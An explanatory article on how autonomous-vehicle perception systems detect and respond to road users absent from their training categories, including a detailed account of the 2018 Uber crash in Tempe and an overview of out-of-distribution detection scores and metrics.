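# How safety-critical models handle kinds of actors absent from their training

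## Fixed category lists, new kinds of actor, and how detection is measured

An automated vehicle depends on machine-learned models to detect the people and vehicles around it and predict their movements. These models learn from recorded scenes in which people have labelled each object with a category from a fixed list, such as car, truck, pedestrian or cyclist. A model that must assign every input to one of its training categories is called a closed-set classifier. Streets also contain kinds of actor that are missing from these lists. Rental e-scooters arrived in large numbers in the late 2010s, followed by delivery robots. Deer and horse riders were already present but were too rare to get a category in many datasets.

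Errors here matter most for vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders. Researchers have built many methods for detecting inputs that fall outside a model's list of categories, some based on the classifier's confidence and some on a separate score. How well these methods work depends a good deal on what counts as new and how researchers measure detection.

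### From sensors to a planned path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, starting with sensors. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi operator Waymo, cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser pulses, and radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. From this data, a detector draws a box around each object and a classifier assigns the box a category; one network usually does both. A tracker links the boxes from successive moments into a history for each object. A trajectory prediction module takes the last few seconds of that history and outputs positions for the next few, often as several possible futures with a probability on each. A planner then picks a path that avoids those predicted positions,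 and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

The category list is applied at the classification step, but it also affects the steps that follow. A pedestrian and a cyclist at the same spot are likely to move differently, so a forecaster often takes the category as an input. The planner needs it too. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VOLA*, point out that driving software usually already encodes what a car or a cyclist means for motion, but has no such entry for a rare object. Information is also lost between modules, which Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, attribute partly to thresholds and filters. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the detector gives a strange object a score of 0.4, the forecaster receives no object at all, although an uncertain detection would have been more useful.

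Some designs depend less on a fixed category list. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and estimates how likely each cell is to contain something, so the system can detect that an object blocks the path even if it misclassifies the object. The perception module typically estimates a class for the contents as well. Other designs are end-to-end, with a single network trained to map sensor data straight to a path or to steering. Such a network has no explicit category list, but it also produces no explicit forecast for an engineer to check, which Wang and colleagues consider a safety problem. In practice the two approaches have mixed. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that many influential end-to-end methods keep structured intermediate representations.

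Waymo's system is a deployed example of the mixture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic attributes and embeddings, learned numerical descriptions that need not correspond to any named category. A second component, a vision-language model with broad knowledge from text and images, provides hints in rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. But Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement on their own, and the system's fast path still uses explicit objects.

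### Why an unseen actor gets a familiar label

A classifier's last layer computes one raw score per category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p. For category k out of K:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Take a classifier with three categories and show it an e-scooter rider. Suppose the logits come out as 3 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and −1 for car. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which add up to about 27.8, and dividing each by that total gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The three probabilities must sum to one, because the denominator is just the sum of the three numerators. No term exists for "e-scooter rider", so the formula shares the rider out among pedestrian, cyclist and car. The largest share, here 0.72, is the softmax confidence. With three categories it can never fall below one third. (Whether predictions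 with 72% confidence are right 72% of the time is a separate property, calibration.)

The formula also discards the overall level of the logits, which is useful information. Subtracting 5 from every logit, which gives −2, −3 and −6, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels. An input that matches every category poorly can therefore get the same 72% as one that matches "pedestrian" well.

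*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) found that only a small fraction of unfamiliar inputs spread their probability evenly across the known categories, so an even spread is not a reliable way to detect them. Adding an "other" category doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can collect training examples of every possible unknown object. Training itself also works against detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't have to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. It may confidently label the dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

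Unlike this textbook classifier, most object detectors either include a "background" category or score each category independently, so they can also assign an unseen actor to none of the actor categories.

### Missed, mislabelled or flagged

A system can therefore respond in three ways to an actor of a kind absent from its training. It may miss the actor, by ignoring the region or treating it as background. It may assign the actor to the nearest known category. Or, if the designers have added a detection method, it may flag the actor as unknown.

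A miss seems the most dangerous of these because the planner receives an empty road, although lidar or an occupancy grid may still register something solid. A forced label at least gives the planner an object with a position, so the vehicle can brake for it. The harm from a wrong label depends on the forecast that comes with it. If "pedestrian" implies walking pace, the forecast for an e-scooter rider will fall short by several metres within a couple of seconds. With a small delivery robot under the same label, the vehicle may only be more cautious than it needs to be.

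Flagging an object as unknown is the only outcome that gives a warning, but the warning carries little information. Zhang and colleagues observe that a deer and a fallen mattress may both be labelled "unknown", though one is a living thing and the other is an obstacle. They propose rating each pixel directly instead of naming the object, using seven ranks of drivability and five of vulnerability, meaning how severe a collision would be. They trained the model in a driving simulator and tested it on photographs of real anomalies such as animals and lost cargo. Its mean recall across vulnerability ranks was 69.4%, against 57.1% for the best model without language training and 53.9% for the best vision-language model working from a prompt. This is a clear gain, but the model still gave the wrong rank, on average, about three times in ten.

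### Three kinds of novelty

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Researchers usually distinguish two types, which Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate with a classifier for cats and dogs. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), has not. A fox is a semantic shift, because neither label is correct for it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two types as independent axes, and an input can shift along both at once, as an e-scooter rider in fog does.

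For road users this division is too coarse, and it helps to separate three cases.

The simplest case is a new category of actor, such as a delivery robot when the training list has only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Every label on the list would be wrong, so the best available output is "unknown".

An actor can also belong to a known category but appear in an unfamiliar role, pose or place. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic with hand signals at the site of a collision. A classifier may well correctly label the officer a pedestrian with high confidence, but the officer is standing in the road on purpose, and the gestures override the usual rules. A person lying in the carriageway or a cyclist on a motorway raises the same difficulty. In each case, the behaviour to expect differs from what is usual for the category, but a novelty detector that examines only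 the image of the object may find nothing unusual.

The remaining case is a known category under changed conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog, at night, or seen through a dirty lens. The label still applies and the behaviour is ordinary, but the sensor data differs from the training data. Researchers do not fully agree on what a detector should do with such an input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for novelty detection, counts a blurry dog as a known dog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) takes the same view for most tasks but makes an exception for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where it can be right to reject anything that departs from the training data. Driving is also high-risk, but a vehicle that reported every pedestrian in fog as unknown would lose the label when it needed it.

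Whether an actor is a new category or a known one moving in an unfamiliar way depends partly on the category list. An e-scooter rider is a new category if the list has "pedestrian" and "cyclist", but a known one if the list has a single entry for "person".

### Overlapping names for the task

Several research communities work on detecting such inputs, under different names. In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort inputs of known categories correctly and reject inputs of unknown ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input comes from a different source or population than the training data. That definition covers new conditions, such as fog, as well as new categories, such as foxes, but most OOD research concentrates on new categories. Yang and colleagues regard OOD detection for classifiers as the same problem as open-set recognition.

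Open-set and OOD experiments usually get their unknowns from different places. An open-set experiment splits one dataset by category, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back four as unknowns. An OOD experiment usually takes its unknowns from a second dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles. The held-back digits share their style, resolution and background with the known ones, while the house numbers differ from the training images in nearly every way. A high score on house numbers is therefore weaker evidence that a model would recognize e-scooters as unknown.

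Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and looks for deviations from it, without having to sort the normal data into categories. It overlaps with the other two when the deviation is a new category. Li and colleagues note that an anomaly may also be a rare example from the training distribution, with no shift involved. A horse-drawn carriage that appears twice in a million training frames is an anomaly on the road but is not out of distribution. "Novelty detection" is often a synonym for anomaly detection, with the emphasis on new categories.

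### Scoring a detector

Nearly all these methods have the same last step. They compute a novelty score for the input and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a detector gives these made-up scores to ten objects, five from the training list and five from outside it:

| Object | On the training list? | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | 0.05 |
| Truck | yes | 0.10 |
| Cyclist | yes | 0.20 |
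| Pedestrian | yes | 0.30 |
| E-scooter rider | no | 0.40 |
| Delivery robot | no | 0.60 |
| Skateboarder | no | 0.65 |
| Pedestrian in fog | yes | 0.70 |
| Horse and rider | no | 0.80 |
| Deer | no | 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ties count half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. Five unknown and five known objects make 25 pairs, each with one unknown and one known object. The detector ranks 22 of them correctly and gets three wrong, because the pedestrian in fog, a known object, scores higher than the unknown e-scooter rider, delivery robot and skateboarder. The AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

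AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, but a vehicle has to use one. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unknown inputs. In this small example, catching four of the five unknowns would be only 80%, so the detector must catch all five, which puts the threshold at 0.40. At that threshold it also flags the pedestrian in fog, one of the five known objects, so the false alarm rate is 20%.

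Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each collection of unknowns. A vehicle cannot do this because nobody knows in advance which unknowns it will meet. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a well-known detector, with one fixed threshold at which it wrongly flagged 5% of known images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the unknown images in one collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a collection of house numbers. It missed half the house numbers even though its AUROC on them was 0.90, which seems good.

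Papers commonly report the second measure as FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but some count unknown inputs as positive and others count known ones. With unknown as positive, FPR@95 is the false alarm rate just described, 20% in the example. With known as positive, the threshold must let 95% of known objects pass, which here means all five, so it must be above 0.70. The e-scooter rider, the delivery robot and the skateboarder then also pass as known, and FPR@95 becomes a miss rate of three out of five unknown objects, or 60%. The scores are the same under both conventions, and so is the AUROC if the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

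Standard references differ on whether known or unknown images count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced ODIN, counts known images as positive. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) does the same, but its successor a year later counts unknown images as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, also counts unknown images as positive, but sets its threshold by the share of known images that the detector classifies correctly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never state which convention they follow.

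## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Flagging a road user as unknown helps only if the forecaster and the planner then respond sensibly. They did not in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. In the last six seconds before impact, the software repeatedly labeled her as an unknown object, and each time it did, it predicted that she would stay where she was.

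The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. It drove itself along a mapped test route while an employee in the driver's seat supervised, with instructions to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, the speed limit was 45 mph, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software detected and predicted at each moment.

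### The labels in the last six seconds

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The sequence below comes from data the NTSB published. The SUV was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
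| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

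Radar detected Herzberg first, from about 107 m away, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds before impact, lidar registered her as a new object and the software changed the label to "other". A single observation gives a position but no speed, so the software predicted that the object would not move. One second later it changed the label back to "vehicle", treated her as another new object, and again predicted no movement. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the "vehicle" label had lasted for 0.3 seconds. From this short history, the software predicted that she was a vehicle travelling along the left lane, parallel to the SUV.

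Over the next second or so, the system switched her label several times between "vehicle" and "other", and its forecast changed each time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it labeled her a "bicycle", which it first predicted would stay still and then, a tenth of a second later, would travel along the left lane. None of these forecasts put her in the SUV's path.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label returned to "other". Herzberg was now partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking towards the right, so the plan could work only if she stood still. At 1.2 seconds, the label changed to "bicycle" for the last time, and the software predicted that she would travel in the SUV's lane. There was no longer room to steer around her, and the software detected an imminent collision for the first time. The SUV hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by a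 few miles per hour, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The software forecast each object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was where objects of that category usually head. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. The tracking history was the list of positions where the sensors had already detected the object.

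The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". The NTSB explains that, because such objects were unknown, their general direction of travel was unknown too. That was reasonable in itself, but the software then treated these objects as static. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it also ignored static objects unless they were directly in the SUV's path. An unknown object one lane away therefore had no effect on how the car drove, even if it was moving steadily towards the SUV's lane.

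The software also discarded the tracking history whenever the label changed. The sensors had observed Herzberg for three seconds by the time the label became "bicycle". At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, she would have moved 4.5 m in that time, more than the width of a lane on that road. But each new forecast used only the history since the last relabelling, often a few tenths of a second. In 0.3 seconds she would have moved about 45 cm, a small distance compared with the size of a person pushing a bicycle. With so little sideways movement on record, the forecast could depend mostly on the category's usual goal.

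Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, considers losing the object's position history a worse error than mislabelling it. He argues that driving systems misclassify objects all the time and are supposed to cope by tracking an object without knowing exactly what it is. The sequence of labels supports his view, since a forecaster that kept all the positions could have detected that the object was crossing the road, whatever its label. It still might not have predicted that the object would keep crossing, because the software assigned objects labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" a goal of travelling along the lane, and the NTSB does not report how it weighed that goal against a long history of sideways movement.

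In early coverage, IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. Templeton had reported the same thing but later corrected it. The software could label people as pedestrians anywhere, but away from a crosswalk it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, which he thinks was probably because she was pushing a bicycle. The confusion is understandable, because one passage of the NTSB report attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, while another says that the software could identify pedestrians and only lacked the goal.

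When the software had continuously labelled someone a pedestrian, it could predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, even if it had not assigned them a goal. Uber's engineers therefore already had a way to forecast the movement of an object whose destination was unknown, but they did not apply it where it was needed most, to objects labelled "other".

The software's categories included both "pedestrian" and "bicycle", so Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, is closest to a known category in an unfamiliar role. The NTSB does not report whether Uber's training data included people pushing bicycles, or how the software classified an object as "other". The crash is therefore poor evidence about how accurately a novelty detector works. It is much more informative about what happens after detection, because the software had an "unknown" category and used it, but the forecast attached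 to that category was wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, cites Tempe among the crashes that justify adding OOD detection and a conservative fallback. Tempe supports the fallback more strongly than the detection, because the software was already flagging the object as unknown.

### Unstable labels as a warning

The system could have treated the constant relabelling as a sign that something was wrong. Other systems also change an object's label while tracking it. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a roadside tracker whose labels drifted as its estimate of an object's size grew. The label that covered most of each track was correct for 47 of 48 objects. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whom the tracker labelled a pedestrian. The paper suggests adding a memory that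 favours the most probable class over an object's whole history.

A vote of this kind would not have corrected the label in Tempe, because "pedestrian" was never among the candidates. It might have stopped the label from switching, and so prevented the repeated loss of the object's tracking history, but the winning label could still have been "vehicle" or "other".

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that the car should have treated the unstable labels as a reason to slow down, giving itself time to resolve the uncertainty. With no other cars on the road, slowing would probably have been safe and would quite likely have saved Herzberg's life. The argument is persuasive for an empty road at night, but whether it works as a general rule depends on how often labels switch on harmless objects, since a car that braked for each of them would create a hazard for the traffic behind it. *Anatomy of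 a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) records similar instability in a Cruise robotaxi, which classified a pedestrian intermittently in the seconds before it struck her in 2023.

### One second without braking

The software did not brake for Herzberg even after it detected the impending collision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software's limits allowed. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. The jerk limit restricted how quickly the brakes could come on.

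When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist.

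If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It did not brake harder just to make the impact less severe.

This design made full braking for a real hazard unlikely. It defined an emergency as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. A second later the car would be closer, so the permitted braking could be enough only if the situation had changed, such as a vehicle ahead speeding up or a pedestrian stepping back.

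The suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 m in that time. According to NTSB data, the alert sounded at the end of the suppression, 0.2 seconds before impact, though IEEE Spectrum reported that it sounded at the start. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay can be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking for a collision the car could no longer avoid, because together they removed a layer of protection.

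### Whether the car could have stopped

The figures in this calculation come from the recorded speeds and Uber's braking limits. They are not an NTSB finding.

Suppose the car travels at speed v and the brakes come on as fast as the jerk limit j allows, until deceleration reaches its limit a. This takes t = a/j = 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. The total stopping distance is:

d = [v·t − j·t³/6] + (v − j·t²/2)² / (2a)

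The expression in brackets is the distance covered while the brakes are coming on, and the last term is the distance covered at full permitted braking. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s. It would have covered 25.6 m while the brakes came on, slowing to 15 m/s, and then about another 16 m before stopping, for a total of about 42 m.

Adding up the recorded speeds from that moment to the impact gives a distance of about 50 m. For 3.9 seconds before impact, the same method gives 76 m and the NTSB gives 74 m, so the error is probably no more than a few metres. The car could therefore have stopped about 8 m short of Herzberg without exceeding its own limits or doing anything the software would have classed as an emergency. The last moment to begin such a stop was about 2.2 seconds before impact.

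At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained (23 m assuming constant speed), and stopping within the limits set by Uber's software would have taken nearly 40 m. The car could brake harder than the software allowed. At 0.92 g, the average deceleration that Tempe police calculated for this car and road surface, it would have stopped in about 21 m, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes cannot do.

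| Seconds before impact | Distance remaining | Distance needed to stop within Uber's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 50 m | about 42 m |
| 1.2 | about 22 m | nearly 40 m |

Without the suppression, the car would have begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact. By the same calculation, with the same limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction is modest because, under the jerk limit, the car would have hit her before the brakes reached their full permitted force. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The wrong forecasts mattered more than the suppression, since a correct one 2.6 seconds before impact would have left room for an ordinary stop.

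The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize commands from both. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and in the 17 cases slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The NTSB also cites a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, in which the same model of car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

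### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone. It did not include the software's errors in the probable cause. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

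The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment procedures, poor supervision of its operators, and too little action against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that at the hearing the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the failings of both the software and the operator as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture.

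The Board also named as factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB has no power to decide legal responsibility. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

Templeton agrees with leaving the software out of the probable cause. He argues that every developer's test vehicles have faults that would cause a crash under a negligent operator, so blaming the faults amounts to blaming road testing itself. This is a fair point about a prototype with a human supervisor, but it is weaker for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, where the software's response to an unknown object is the main protection left. The NTSB did not excuse the software, and found that Uber had failed to manage a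 foreseeable risk, since people often cross roads between junctions and Uber trained its operators to expect them.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company also set up a separate safety department.

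The changes to the software addressed most of the design choices described above:

- The forecaster kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could now have the goal of crossing the road.
- Uber removed the one-second suppression and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The car braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of the impact.
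- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms. This is weak evidence about the original trade-off, because the cars were now travelling at 25 mph or less instead of 45. At lower speeds a car has more time to confirm a hazard before it has to brake hard.

The NTSB also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, and that the federal road safety regulator require and evaluate safety reports from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to Uber as closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit. It does not list the two recommendations to the regulator as closed.

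Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version detected Herzberg 88 m away, labelled her a pedestrian and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, early enough to prevent the collision. The NTSB notes that this version included other changes, so the result does not isolate the benefit of keeping the tracking history. Because the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, the simulation also did not test how it would respond to a moving object that it labelled "other".

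## An image classifier shown a class it never learned

Uber's software had to decide when an object was "other". Researchers have mostly studied that kind of decision on photographs, because they can train a classifier on all but one category and check whether a novelty score detects the missing one. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified about 95% of new images of the three correctly. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance, a common novelty score, separated them from the known images with an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

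Few people would mistake a dog for a cat or a truck, but the result fits Li and colleagues' point that a classifier only has to learn what separates its own categories. They argue that such a classifier should not be used to detect novelty at all, and that a better score will not fix the problem. This is a strong claim, and there is a good deal of evidence against it, including a finding that more accurate classifiers are also better at rejecting unknowns.

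### The main novelty scores

Most of an image classifier's network turns the image x into features f(x), typically a list of several hundred numbers or more. The last layer turns the features into the logits, z_1 to z_K. Three of the best-known novelty scores need only the logits. With the signs used here, a higher score means a more novel image.

- Maximum softmax probability: s(x) = −max_k p_k, where p_k is the softmax probability of category k
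- Maximum logit: s(x) = −max_k z_k
- Energy: s(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The first of these simply treats low softmax confidence as a sign of novelty. Unlike the other two, it ignores the overall level of the logits, as three made-up inputs show:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 0 | 0.9995 | 9 | −9.0005 |
| 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | 3 | −3.0005 |
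| 3, 3, 3 | 0.3333 | 3 | −4.0986 |

The second input's logits are 6 lower than the first's in every category, so the two inputs have the same softmax confidence. The second input is 6 points more novel by both the energy score and the maximum-logit score, because it matches its best category much less strongly.

When one category dominates, energy is almost exactly the negative of the largest logit. The two differ more when several categories have similar logits. The third input has the same maximum logit as the second, but its energy indicates a more familiar input because all three categories contribute to the sum. Its softmax confidence is the lowest of the three, which indicates the most novel input.

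Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend the maximum logit because unfamiliar images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude, and softmax cancels out much of that information. On six standard benchmarks, switching from softmax confidence to the maximum logit raised the AUROC of well-trained networks by a modest 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. For each known category c, it takes the mean μ_c of the training images' features, and it also uses a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary and in which directions. The score is the distance to the nearest category mean:

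s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where known images vary little. Suppose two features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

Vaze and colleagues credit Bendale and Boult with the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition, OpenMax. For each category, OpenMax averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly, and measures how far each of those images lies from the average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new image, the fitted distribution gives a weight w_k between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the image lies farther from category k's average than nearly all of the training images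 did. OpenMax moves that share of each logit to a new "unknown" category:

z′_k = z_k(1 − w_k)

z′_unknown = z_1w_1 + z_2w_2 + … + z_Kw_K

(The full method adjusts only the highest-ranked categories, with smaller weights for those lower in the ranking.) The e-scooter rider from earlier had logits of 3 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and −1 for car. If the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the logits become 1.5, 1.5 and −1, and "unknown" gets the amounts removed, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Softmax over all four then gives "unknown" the largest probability, about 0.44. This lets the classifier answer "none of these", but only if the rider's logits are far from those of ordinary pedestrians and cyclists.

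### Features that separate cats from trucks

All of these scores depend on the features. If a dog and a cat have the same features, the last layer gives them the same logits, and every score rates them as equally novel. This nearly happened in the dog experiment. When Li and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, a network probably needs little more than a way to detect furry animals, which would also respond to dogs. Similarly, a network that only has to tell pedestrians from cars may learn to detect an upright human figure, which would not distinguish an e-scooter rider from a pedestrian.

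*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a related argument about classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as medical scans. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help a classifier tell one disease from another. The paper proves that an idealized form of training, which keeps only the information needed to predict the label, discards this knowledge completely. A detector would need it to reject a photograph of a field. Using features from a network pretrained on other data fixed this.

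A network that has to distinguish many more than three categories must learn more features, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 categories), Textures (surface patterns), and iNaturalist (wild species). For each network and source, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of images labeled as known or unknown. A real detector never gets such labels, so the oracle's AUROC on new images estimates the best AUROC any feature-based score could reach.

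On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate images of known classes from images of unknown ones. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, and it shrank only slowly as networks grew. The largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might find differences it misses. The oracle also uses only the second-to-last layer, and earlier layers may keep information that later ones discard. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks and found that GRAM, which uses layers from shallow to deep, was among the strongest and most consistent.

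Real detectors performed much worse than the oracle, so the features often contained useful information that the detectors' scores did not use. This second problem may matter more in practice. To find out why it occurred, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever number gave the best detection, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

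A developer cannot use this method, because choosing the directions requires examples of the unknown images. The chosen directions also don't transfer well to other kinds of unknown images. For one vision transformer, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and wild species.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently measured the same kind of gap in 19 settings across seven datasets. A linear classifier trained with labels separated known from unknown with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap. The gap was small when the unknown category was office memos, where the labelled classifier reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.937. It was much larger for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where the labelled classifier reached 0.882 and every detector scored between 0.51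 and 0.60.

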